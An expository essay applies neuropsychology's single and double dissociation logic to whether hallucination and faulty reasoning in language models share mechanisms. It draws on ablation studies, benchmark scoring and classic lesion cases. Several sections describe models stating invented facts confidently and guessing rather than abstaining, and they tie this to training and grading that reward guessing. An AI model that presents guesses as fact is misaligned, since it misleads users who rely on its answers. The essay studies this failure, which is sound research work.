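# Using dissociation logic to test whether hallucination and faulty reasoning in language models share mechanisms

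## Hallucination, faulty reasoning and what sharing a mechanism would mean

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that produces its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These models make at least two kinds of mistakes. They state falsehoods as fact, which most people call hallucination, and they draw conclusions that do not follow from their premises. It is an open question whether both failures come from the same internal parts. One way to investigate it comes from neuropsychology, which has long inferred how the mind is organised from which abilities brain damage destroys and which it spares.

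### One question, three wrong answers

One example question is how old Mary Shelley was when *Frankenstein* first appeared. She was born on 30 August 1797 and the book was published on 1 January 1818, so the answer is 20.

A model might give her birth date as 12 March 1794 and conclude that she was 23. It might give both dates correctly, subtract 1797 from 1818 and answer 21, although her 1818 birthday was eight months away. Or it might correctly work out that her last birthday fell in August 1817, and then write that 1817 minus 1797 is 30.

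The invented birth date is a confabulation, a false statement produced fluently and without intent to deceive. Neurologists use the word for patients who fill gaps in memory this way. In a language model, it means an invented factual answer given when the model lacks the knowledge or fails to retrieve it. "Hallucination" is a looser term, which some researchers use for any false or unsupported output, including bad reasoning. The answer 21 is a logical error, a conclusion that does not follow from premises that the user supplied or the model stated correctly. The answer 30 is also a logical error, strictly speaking, but the plan of the argument is sound and only the subtraction is wrong. Researchers looking for a faulty component should keep 21 and 30 apart, since choosing what to subtract and doing the subtraction may well depend on different mechanisms.

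Many real errors are hard to classify as either hallucination or faulty reasoning. The argument that led to the answer 23 is valid given a birth date in 1794, but a grader who looks only at the final number would record a failure on a reasoning problem. Errors in a long chain of steps are even harder to classify. If a model writes 1797 in its first line and 1779 in its fifth, we can't tell from the text alone whether it retrieved the date again and got it wrong or failed to carry a stated premise forward.

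### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it.

Two kinds of sublayer add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of the question can bring in information from the position of the word "Shelley". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the stream by adding its own vector, scaled by how active the neuron is. *Understanding LLMs*, an online introduction, describes the two kinds as "information-moving attention heads" and "feature-storing MLP sub-layers", which is a rough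 but useful summary.

Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can ask how much each one matters to a particular choice. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, do this for the choice between answering and abstaining, that is, declining to answer or admitting ignorance. They take the model's score for the likeliest token that would begin an answer and subtract its score for the likeliest token that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The result is a margin, Δ, and a positive Δ means that the model prefers to answer. With the final normalisation step held fixed, the margin splits into a sum:

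Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here each v is the contribution of one attention head or MLP sublayer, positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours abstaining, and κ is the remainder.

The last notion is a direction, an axis in the space of these vectors. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how models form features, their internal representations of concepts, as directions. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports directions that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film as something it can recall facts about. Intervening on these directions changed how often a chat model refused to answer. Layers, heads, neurons, directions and pieces of a weight matrix all count as components because an experimenter can intervene on any of them, for instance by ablation, which removes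 or replaces a component's contribution.

### Capacities and failures

Recall and reasoning are capacities. Confabulation and logical error are failures, and a single failure can involve more than one capacity. A model that cannot retrieve Shelley's birth date might just admit it. To confabulate, it has to fail at recall and then answer anyway. Leaving lucky guesses aside:

P(confabulation) = P(recall fails) × P(model answers, given that recall fails)

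Suppose a model fails to recall the answer to 40% of questions and answers half of those anyway, so it confabulates on 20% of all questions. Damaging recall until it fails on 80% of questions would raise that rate to 40%. Damaging whatever produces "I don't know", so that the model answers every question, would also raise it to 40%, even with recall unchanged. Someone who counted only false answers could not tell the two kinds of damage apart.

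Two OpenAI models show this dissociation, recalling facts about equally well but confabulating at very different rates. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains far more often and makes many fewer errors, yet its share of correct answers is only slightly lower.

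In a logical error, as in a hallucination, a step goes wrong and then nothing stops the model from stating the result. An experiment that separates recall from reasoning concerns only the first part of each failure. Even if models recall and reason through separate mechanisms, they could still fail to withhold both kinds of error for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that the stop can fail on its own. Across ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found that the margin Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. A random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. They therefore call hallucination a failure of control rather than of knowledge. One of their three question sets requires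 several steps of inference, with a needed document removed. But they did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, which include typical logical errors.

### Three hypotheses

Researchers can compare the two failures by altering a model's components and measuring which ones change the rate of confabulation and which change the rate of logical errors. Components that the model needs for any coherent output do not count as evidence of a shared mechanism, because damaging them degrades all of its output.

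If hallucination and faulty reasoning have separate causes, the sets of model components that produce them do not overlap. Fixing one failure would then leave the other unchanged. Each would also need its own monitor, because a probe (a small classifier that predicts a property such as correctness from a model's internal activations) trained on invented facts would not detect an invalid inference.

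If hallucination and faulty reasoning have a common cause, one set of components drives both, and altering it raises or lowers both rates together. The cause could be a weak check on uncertainty, if the model fails to abstain when either a recalled fact or a reasoning step is uncertain. It could also be pressure to answer, or the broader tendency to over-comply with users, which *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) links to a very small set of neurons. One repair would then reduce both failures, and a single monitor could cover them.

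Partial overlap means that some components affect the rates of both hallucination and faulty reasoning, while others affect only one. In the obvious case, two separate sources of error feed a shared decision about whether to answer. Repairing that decision would reduce both kinds of false output by making the model abstain more often, without improving its recall or reasoning. A monitor on the shared stage would miss any upstream error that leaves no sign of uncertainty. How much of each failure passes through the shared stage therefore matters more than whether the stage exists.

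A shared remedy is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, comes close to the common-cause view by arguing that three reliability problems all call for better-calibrated abstention. Models invoke tools they do not have, small models garble a text when told to remove sensitive passages, and, according to a theorem, any system that always answers and reasons consistently must hallucinate on some problems, even in basic arithmetic. But Ravikumar assigns each problem a different source and claims only that one intervention suits them all. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewards "I don't know" and reduces wrong answers, and its experiments include mathematics problems. That reduction could happen under any of the three hypotheses, because abstaining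 replaces a wrong answer with no answer, whatever produced the wrong one.

### Why training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a pressure to answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

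The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

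error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch in probabilities that ordinary pretraining tends to make small. For a birthday that never occurs in the training text, nothing marks out the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the test error is high and false output must follow. In a simplified setting they also show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear over and over, and models rarely miss them.

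Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A system that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The second half of the argument explains why developers don't end up with something more like that. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or an abstention. A guess with any chance p of being right therefore scores p on average, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. The ten include tests of mathematics and programming, so the scoring encourages guessing at an uncertain step in a calculation as well as at an uncertain date.

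They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. In their 2026 paper, they also measured how the usual scoring discourages a fix. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but when each error lost one point, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

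*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better scoring may reduce some hallucinations but cannot remove their source, because a transformer has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks grounds for an answer. That premise seems too strong, since the directions that Ferrando and colleagues found and the margins in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* are imperfect signals that the model lacks such grounds.

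*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the more useful criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both the inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate the two empirically. Their account also does not identify the model components involved. A pressure that acts on all of training could shape one small circuit or hundreds of unrelated ones.

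Their account also gives errors different origins. Models get birthdays wrong because birthdays are arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn. Counting letters does follow a pattern, but DeepSeek-V3 handles it badly because it represents text as tokens rather than letters. It answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word and counts one. The two errors arise differently, but both persist because graders reward guessing. If anything, this favours partial overlap over a single common cause.

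### The four error types of PRISM

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 9,448 questions meant to distinguish four kinds of error, all of which they call hallucination. The table gives their definitions and the error rates for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after further training on worked solutions to school mathematics problems.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Before | After |
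|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | The model has stored wrong or outdated information | 43.15% | 67.02% |
| Knowledge missing | The model lacks the information that the question requires | 11.95% | 29.56% |
| Reasoning error (mathematics only) | The model has the facts but fails to combine them | 94.99% | 89.09% |
| Instruction-following error | The model has the knowledge and the reasoning, but its output breaks an explicit constraint | 35.28% | 61.87% |

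Only the "knowledge missing" type closely matches confabulation. Its questions concern recent news, fictional entities and private information, so the right response is to recognise the gap in knowledge. A model that repeats a wrong birth date it has stored has no such gap to recognise. The questions for reasoning errors contain all the premises needed. But Wu and colleagues classify by the design of the question, without inspecting each answer, so the 21 and the 30 of the Shelley example would fall into the same category, as would a date miscopied halfway through.

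Across 24 models, the ranking on knowledge errors matched the ranking on reasoning errors more closely than the ranking on any other error type. This is weak support for a common cause, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of missing-knowledge errors (5.57%) but a reasoning error rate of 24.67%, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest reasoning error rate (17.19%) but a missing-knowledge error rate of 12.80%. Those two models differ in so many respects that the contrast is weak evidence about whether the errors share a mechanism.

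The training result in the table looks like better evidence, since it starts from one model and the errors move in opposite directions, as separate causes would predict. But mathematics improved by only six points, the model still fails nearly nine problems in ten, and instruction following got worse by more than either kind of knowledge. The narrow training may have damaged the model broadly. It may also have taught the model always to produce an answer. Ravikumar cites other researchers' comparison of two pairs of models, in which reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average. Nobody can tell from the PRISM scores whether the retrained Llama lost knowledge or only stopped abstaining when it didn't have the answer.

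## What single and double dissociations show

Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. Reviewing the evidence in 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber thought it premature to conclude from this pattern alone that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. He proposed a stronger test, the double dissociation, which became standard in the field.

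### Why a single dissociation can mislead

Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. As Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), this leaves open whether other brain areas also contribute to visual discrimination and whether the temporal lobes also have other functions. To find out, a researcher has to test visual discrimination after damage elsewhere and test other abilities after temporal damage.

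Suppose that patients with temporal damage have trouble telling objects apart by sight but can still do so by touch. The temporal lobes might serve sight and not touch, or they might serve both, with touch needing less of them, so that sight fails first. Teuber called the second possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

He had good reason to take it seriously, because Karl Lashley had found something like it in rats. *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (Lashley, 1930) reported that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze. The habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore run the simple maze normally and do badly in the complex one. This is a single dissociation, even though no region of the cortex is specific to complex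 mazes.

The maze comparison was fairly weak evidence, because Lashley compared another researcher's rats with his own and had no large series of different mazes. But a colleague's experiments with monkeys pointed to the same conclusion. After losing their frontal or parietal lobes, the monkeys could still open several simple puzzle boxes, but they could not open a box that combined the same latches, even though they had kept every elementary skill it required.

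Lashley also found that one area can have a specialised role in one task and a general role in another. Rats lost a habit based on telling light from dark only when he destroyed the area striata, the main visual region of the cortex. They lost the maze habit when he destroyed that region or any other of equal size. Loss of sight alone does not explain why destroying the area striata abolished the maze habit, because blinding trained rats did not affect the habit, and destroying the area abolished it even in rats that had been blind when they learned the maze.

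Teuber inferred from this work that any sizeable lesion may have two effects, a specific one that depends on its location and a general one that depends on its size. A single dissociation cannot separate the two effects.

### The argument from a double dissociation

Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. In a double dissociation, patient A performs normally on task I (say, discrimination by touch) and badly on task II (discrimination by sight). Patient B, whose lesion is somewhere else, performs normally on task II and badly on task I. As Davies reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

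1. A does badly on task II, so task II depends on an area that includes the site of A's lesion.
2. B does well on task II, so that area does not extend to the site of B's lesion.
3. B does badly on task I despite doing well on task II, so task I is not simply the hardier of the two. This removes the explanation that A's lesion weakened the basis of both tasks and only the easier one survived.
4. A's lesion therefore damaged something that task II needs and task I does not. Exchanging the patients gives the matching conclusion about B's lesion and task I.

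The argument depends mostly on the third step, which assumes that whether one task withstands damage better than another doesn't depend on the amount of damage. The conclusion is also limited to sight and touch. An area that serves sight and not touch could still serve hearing, on which Teuber had no evidence.

Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study patients to identify the mind's components rather than to locate them in the brain, later dropped the requirement that the two lesions be in different places. They infer separate components from the opposite patterns of performance alone. Researchers who ablate part of a language model know exactly where the lesion is, so they can use Teuber's stricter definition without added difficulty.

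### Patients HM and KF

The best-known application concerns memory. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that new material had to pass through short-term memory, which holds information such as a telephone number for a few seconds, to reach long-term memory. On this hierarchical model, long-term memory requires everything that short-term memory requires, and something more.

Surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. His case is evidence against the view that a single store serves both kinds of memory, unless long-term memory merely demands more of that store. It is consistent with the hierarchical model, because the surgery could have removed the extra component that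 long-term memory needs and left the rest working.

KF had the reverse pattern. A severe head injury had damaged his left parietal lobe. When someone read him two digits, he could recall only the first, and he also did poorly with letters and words. But he learned pairs of items for later recall as well as healthy people do. His learning should have been impaired if everything enters long-term memory through the short-term store. When Elizabeth Warrington described the case to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her it was "theoretically impossible". They published it together, and researchers moved towards models in which information can enter long-term memory without passing through the store used for repeating digits.

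KF's single dissociation was enough to refute the hierarchical model because it was inconsistent with that model. HM's dissociation was equally clear, but the model allowed for it. How much a single dissociation shows therefore depends on which theories rule it out. HM still matters to the argument, because without him a sceptic could say that repeating digits is just more easily disrupted, or that short-term memory depends on long-term memory and not the other way round. The two patients together make both replies much harder to defend.

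One patient's errors similarly challenged theories of reading at the time, which held that a reader must convert print into sound before reaching its meaning. The patient, known as GR, had survived a missile injury to the left side of his brain. He read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". "Hangman" shares no sounds with "guilty", so GR must have got at least part of the meaning without sounding the word out. A count of his mistakes would have missed this, and a count would also miss what can be learned from the wrong answers 21 and 30 in the Mary Shelley example.

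### Resource artefacts

If a patient can read common words but not rare ones, nobody would propose separate brain systems for the two, since rare words are simply harder to read. This pattern is a resource artefact, a dissociation that arises because two tasks need different amounts of one shared resource. The resource might be a number of surviving cells or the capacity of a store, as long as damage reduces it and having less of it never improves performance.

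Surprisingly, one shared resource can also produce what looks like a double dissociation. Suppose that task I tolerates moderate damage and then collapses, while task II declines gently throughout. Two patients with different amounts of damage might score like this:

| Patient | Shared resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90 | 60 |
| B | 30% | 20 | 40 |

Patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does the reverse. These dissociations are opposite, but the only difference between the patients is that B has lost more of the same resource. The table shows A scoring higher than B on both tasks, which is a sign of this greater loss. Bullinaria's *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* shows the same reversal between tasks in a small artificial network as damage to it increases.

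Now suppose that B had scored 75 on task II. A would still be better on task I, by 90 to 20, but B would be better on task II, by 75 to 60. This is an absolute crossover, and no single resource that helps both tasks can produce it, whatever the shape of the two curves. To see why, let *f*(*r*) and *g*(*r*) be the scores on tasks I and II of a patient with an amount *r* of the resource, where neither score ever falls as *r* rises. Then:

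- A beats B on task I, so *f*(*r*_A) > *f*(*r*_B), which is possible only if *r*_A > *r*_B.
- B beats A on task II, so *g*(*r*_B) > *g*(*r*_A), which is possible only if *r*_B > *r*_A.

A cannot have both more and less of the resource than B, so the hypothesis of a single resource fails. (State-trace analysis, which plots the scores on two tasks against each other over many conditions, extends this reasoning beyond two patients.)

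Some patients do show this crossover. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), cites KT, who read all regular and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words, which break the usual spelling rules. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. If WB read irregular words about as well as other real words, each patient was far better than the other at one of the tasks. The usual explanation is that skilled readers have one route that looks up whole words and another that converts letters into sounds by rule. But Bullinaria points out that components working in series could also produce the pattern, so the crossover rules out a single resource but doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

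The proof also assumes that the resource helps both tasks, which may fail in language models. Raising a model's readiness to answer, for example, will tend to produce more correct answers to answerable questions but fewer correct abstentions on unanswerable ones. One copy of a model might answer 80% of answerable questions correctly and abstain on 30% of unanswerable ones, while a more cautious copy scores 60% and 70%, so a difference in a single setting can produce an absolute crossover. The Llama model that Wu and colleagues retrained on mathematics may be a real case. Its errors on the two kinds of question moved in opposite directions, which a greater readiness to answer might explain but a single resource that helped with both could not.

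A double dissociation can also appear when two tasks share the same two components. Suppose both tasks use M1 and M2, but task I depends heavily on M1 and task II on M2. Partial damage to M1 then impairs mostly task I, and partial damage to M2 impairs mostly task II, so the patients show opposite patterns of impairment even though both tasks use both components.

### Classical, strong and trend dissociations

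Shallice, who had thought a case like KF impossible, later sorted dissociations by how convincing they are. His categories can be illustrated with two tests on which healthy people average 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and any score below 70 counts as impaired.

In a classical dissociation, the patient scores in the normal range on one task and is impaired on the other (say, 98 and 45). In a strong dissociation, the patient is impaired on both tasks but much worse on one (say, 65 and 20). A trend dissociation is a reliable but modest difference between two impaired scores (say, 60 and 50), and it is the weakest evidence of the three because a small difference in task difficulty could easily explain it. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, argues that relying on classical and strong dissociations reduces the risk of artefacts. Possible artefacts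 include unequal demands on a resource, differences between patients that existed before the injury, and reorganisation of the brain after it.

The classical type of dissociation depends on a cut-off, so a trivial difference between two scores can meet the definition. If the cut-off is 70, a patient who scores 71 on one task and 69 on the other qualifies. If someone's true ability on both tasks were exactly at the cut-off, and the measurement errors were independent, one score would fall above it and the other below it about half the time.

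Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, used simulations to test the conventional criteria for a dissociation, which are normal performance on one task and impaired performance on the other. These criteria often produced false dissociations in simulated healthy people, and the rate was very high in simulated patients whose deficits on the two tasks were equal. Errors fell to a low or acceptable level when Crawford and Garthwaite also required the gap between the patient's two scores to be unusual compared with the gaps found in healthy people. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that the unusual gap is the only logically necessary requirement. Dropping the other two makes real dissociations easier to detect.

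A classical double dissociation can still be a resource artefact, even when the gaps between scores are large. Suppose patient A scores 71 on task I and 40 on task II, while patient B scores 69 and 100. Both meet the classical definition, in opposite directions. But they differ by only two points on task I, which could be noise. If we treat those two scores as equal, B is just the less damaged patient, and task I is insensitive to damage over that range. Davies concludes from such cases that a significant crossover between the patients matters more than whether any score is normal. This is convenient for ablation experiments, because a language model has no healthy population to define a normal range, but a researcher can compare two ablated copies directly on each task.

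### Three assumptions about minds and damage

Even a clear crossover is evidence about the normal mind only if certain assumptions about minds in general and the effects of damage are true. Davies sets out three that cognitive neuropsychologists rely on.

Modularity means that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, much as a stereo system consists of an amplifier and speakers. The components need not be completely isolated or do only one job. Patterns of loss can help identify the mind's parts only if it has such components.

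The assumption of subtractivity is that damage removes or weakens components without creating new ones. As Max Coltheart, one of the founders of the field, put it, brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". A patient who finds a new way to do a task does not necessarily violate this assumption, because the workaround may use old components in a new way. But the workaround can produce a normal score, which can mislead an examiner into concluding that the usual component is intact. Retraining a model can add components as well as remove them, which is one more reason to be careful with the Llama result.

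Universality is the assumption that healthy people share the same arrangement of components, though some people's components may work better than others'. This assumption lets psychologists combine evidence from HM and KF in one argument. They generally avoid averaging such patients' scores, because injury may have damaged any two of them differently. Averaging HM's and KF's scores would hide the dissociation, since the result would show mediocre memory of both kinds.

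The proof about crossovers needs a stricter assumption than universality, because it uses the same two curves for both patients. If A had always been exceptional at task I, A could beat B on it with less of the resource left. The same objection applies to the crossover between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in the results of Wu and colleagues, since the two models' performance may not depend on a shared resource in the same way. This objection doesn't apply to two ablated copies of one model, because they start from identical weights.

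Neuropsychologists must also assume that at least some separate components of the mind occupy separate places in the brain. If all of them were spread through the same tissue, nearly any injury would damage every one, and no dissociation would appear however modular the mind was. When two separate components are close together, one injury will usually damage both, and the patient will lose two otherwise unrelated abilities. This is why neuropsychologists give little weight to associations, in which two deficits occur together. Similarly, if removing an entire layer of a language model increased both its invented facts and its invalid inferences, that would be poor evidence of a shared mechanism, because a layer is large enough to contain two unrelated mechanisms.

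### From proof to likelihood

Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" required double dissociation. Lawrence Weiskrantz, another neuropsychologist, noted in 1968 that the inference was logically insufficient, but in 1989 he called it "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

Davies thinks a double dissociation supports separate components by inference to the best explanation. Researchers list the serious candidate explanations and ask which is best, given everything else they know. He thinks critics have made too much of the lack of certainty, since no science deduces its theories from its data, and he observes that nobody publishes papers dismissing reaction times as evidence. Critics often write as if neuropsychology relied on a special rule of logic leading from double dissociations to separate modules, and then show that the rule is invalid, but Davies finds hardly any neuropsychologists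 who clearly endorse such a rule.

"Best" can mean two things here, a distinction that Davies takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. One explanation may be the most probable, while another would give the most understanding if it were true. Only probability has a formula. Write DD for the observation of a double dissociation, T₂ for a theory with two separate routes and T₁ for a theory with one. Bayes' theorem gives

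P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last term is the odds on two routes before anyone saw the patients. The term in the middle is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence shifts those odds. To see what it depends on, Davies imagines a brain with only two locations and makes up some probabilities of finding a double dissociation in a pair of patients:

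| Lesions of the two patients | One route, spread over the whole brain | Two routes, both spread over the whole brain | Two routes in separate places |
|---|---|---|---|
| In different places | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| In the same place | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

The theory of two routes does not specify where the routes are, so he gives the last two columns equal weight. If nobody knows where the lesions are, and they are as likely to be in different places as in the same one, the probability of a double dissociation with two routes is the average of 0.001, 0.001, 0.1 and 0, or 0.0255. With one route it is 0.001, so the likelihood ratio is 25.5 in favour of two routes. If scans show that the lesions are in different places, only the top row applies and the ratio rises to 50.5. Meeting Teuber's condition on lesion sites therefore roughly doubles the strength of the evidence in this example. If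 the scans show lesions in the same place, the ratio is 0.5, and the double dissociation counts slightly against two routes.

The equal weighting matters a good deal. If *q* is the probability that the two routes, if they exist, are in separate places, Davies's figures give a likelihood ratio of 1 + 99*q* for lesions in different places. The ratio is 50.5 when *q* is one half, but only about 2 when *q* is 1%. It also falls from 50.5 to 25.5 if the routes are as likely as not to have swapped places between the two patients, so this inference also depends on a version of universality.

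Strong evidence can also fail to overturn a strong prior. If earlier findings had put the odds at 100 to 1 against two routes, a likelihood ratio of 25.5 favoring two routes would still leave the odds at about 4 to 1 against.

Nick Chater, one of the sceptics, concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that each case must be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. Davies could accept nearly all of that. In practice, the two sides disagree about the denominator, P(DD | T₁), which is how often a system without separate parts would produce the pattern anyway. The 0.001 in the example is invented, but researchers can estimate real figures by damaging artificial networks. A double dissociation is powerful evidence for separate parts if the true figure is tiny, but hardly any evidence if it is close to P(DD | T₂).

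A likelihood ratio also compares only the theories included in it. The cases of HM and KF favour two routes over one, but the routes could still share components, as long as each also has its own. Suppose that one ablation made a language model confabulate more without affecting its logic, and another did the reverse. That would count against a single common cause, but separate causes and partly overlapping causes would both predict it, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses would be close to 1. To choose between them, researchers would have to look for another component whose removal changes both failures, and it would have to be small enough that it did not simply contain two neighbouring mechanisms, one for each failure.

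## How a system without separate parts can produce a double dissociation

Since the 1970s, researchers have damaged artificial networks to find out how often a system without separate parts produces a double dissociation. Davies had to invent a figure for this. The frequency depends heavily on the system's size and on how the experimenter picks the lesions.

### Abstract and concrete words

Two brain-damaged patients had opposite difficulties with reading. CAV read 55% of abstract words correctly but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words and only 13% of abstract ones. If the two read alike before their injuries, this absolute crossover rules out a single shared resource. It does not by itself show that the brain has separate systems for abstract and concrete words.

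In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) obtained both deficits from a network that has no such systems. The network, which he had built with Shallice, pronounces a word by way of its meaning. Letter units feed a small hidden layer, which activates some of the 98 units representing features of meaning. These then drive the units for sounds. A few "clean-up" units are connected in a loop with the meaning units. If the letters activate a slightly wrong set of features, the clean-up units push that set towards a meaning the network has learned.

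The network uses both the direct pathway from the letters and the clean-up circuit for every word, but concrete words depend more on the clean-up circuit because they have more features of meaning than abstract words. Abstract words depend more on the direct pathway. Removing connections between the letters and the hidden layer therefore impaired mostly abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units impaired mostly concrete ones.

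Bullinaria thinks the only dispute here is about the word "module". The two locations contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and a lesion in each has the expected effect. He suggests there would be less confusion if modellers stopped using the term "module".

That seems a fair account of the average effect of each lesion, but the effects of individual lesions were less consistent. Malharin and Magnuson (2023) point out in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network* that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit. They found something similar in a simpler network with only two sets of units, one for sounds and one for meanings. They trained ten versions of it on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each version and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from sound to meaning. At every level of damage, some copies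 had more trouble with abstract words and others with concrete ones. Damage to the connections among the meaning units led only to concrete deficits. The network had therefore developed some division of labour, but a division between two pathways could not explain the double dissociation, because both deficits arose from damage to a single pathway.

Two tasks that normally use the same components to the same degree can still dissociate, solely because damage to a component can be worked around in one task but not the other. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit. Most people do both standing up, with the right hand. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the left but can no longer write legibly. Someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit.

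### A circuit whose parts do not match its tasks

A system can also have separate parts that a double dissociation misidentifies. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) studied a small electrical circuit that performs two tasks on a stream of the letters a and b. In repetition, it outputs each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it keeps outputting one letter and ignores whatever comes next. They cut each wire in turn and damaged each component, some in several ways. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine only rehearsal, and 16 both.

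The circuit that produced these results is a flip-flop, the basic element of computer memory, and it consists of seven simple logic gates. Roughly, the gates on one side admit the input or shut it out, and those on the other side form a loop that stores the current letter. Both tasks use both sides, because in repetition each letter passes through the loop on its way to the output, and in rehearsal a letter has to be admitted before the loop can hold it. Someone who saw only the results might well draw a diagram with three boxes, one for repetition, one for rehearsal and one that chooses between them.

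A lesion can still affect only one task. Cutting a wire that carries the loop's output back into it still lets incoming letters reach the output, but nothing holds a letter after the input is shut out. Blocking the signal that switches the loop from b back to a still lets the circuit hold a letter, but in repetition it sticks at b as soon as the first b arrives.

Davies's modest conclusion is therefore correct for this circuit, because rehearsal needs the feedback wire and repetition does not. It would be a mistake to infer a module *for* rehearsal, since the wire does nothing useful without the rest of the loop, which repetition also uses.

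Chater and Ganis blame the usual assumption that damage just lowers how well a component works. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Damage can turn it into any of the 16 possible two-input gates. Two altered gates may give the right output for the same share of inputs, and so be equally damaged by that measure, yet affect the two tasks very differently. No single number for the gate's remaining capacity would predict which task fails.

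### One setting pushed in opposite directions

With only seven gates, nearly every part of the flip-flop is crucial to something. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, had already designed a network in which no unit is special. It draws either a spiral or a closed loop by repeatedly applying one equation:

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1))

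Plotting each value of x against the previous one gives a spiral if λ is less than 2 and a loop if it is greater. Each term in the equation is computed by a group of units, and the units within a group are about equally important for drawing both the spiral and the loop.

Suppose that the network uses λ = 1.95 for spirals and λ = 2.05 for loops. The number λ measures the strength of feedback in the network. A lesion that removes mostly excitatory connections, which raise the activity of other units, weakens the feedback, and one that removes mostly inhibitory connections strengthens it. Changes of 5% are enough:

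| Lesion | When asked for a spiral | When asked for a loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | λ = 1.95, spiral | λ = 2.05, loop |
| Feedback × 0.95 | λ = 1.85, spiral | λ = 1.95, spiral (wrong) |
| Feedback × 1.05 | λ = 2.05, loop (wrong) | λ = 2.15, loop |

One lesion abolishes loops and spares spirals, and the other does the reverse, yet the two differ only in whether they raise or lower a single number. A resource artefact could not produce this pattern, which arises here because more feedback helps one task and harms the other. A greater readiness to answer can have the same kind of mixed effect in a language model.

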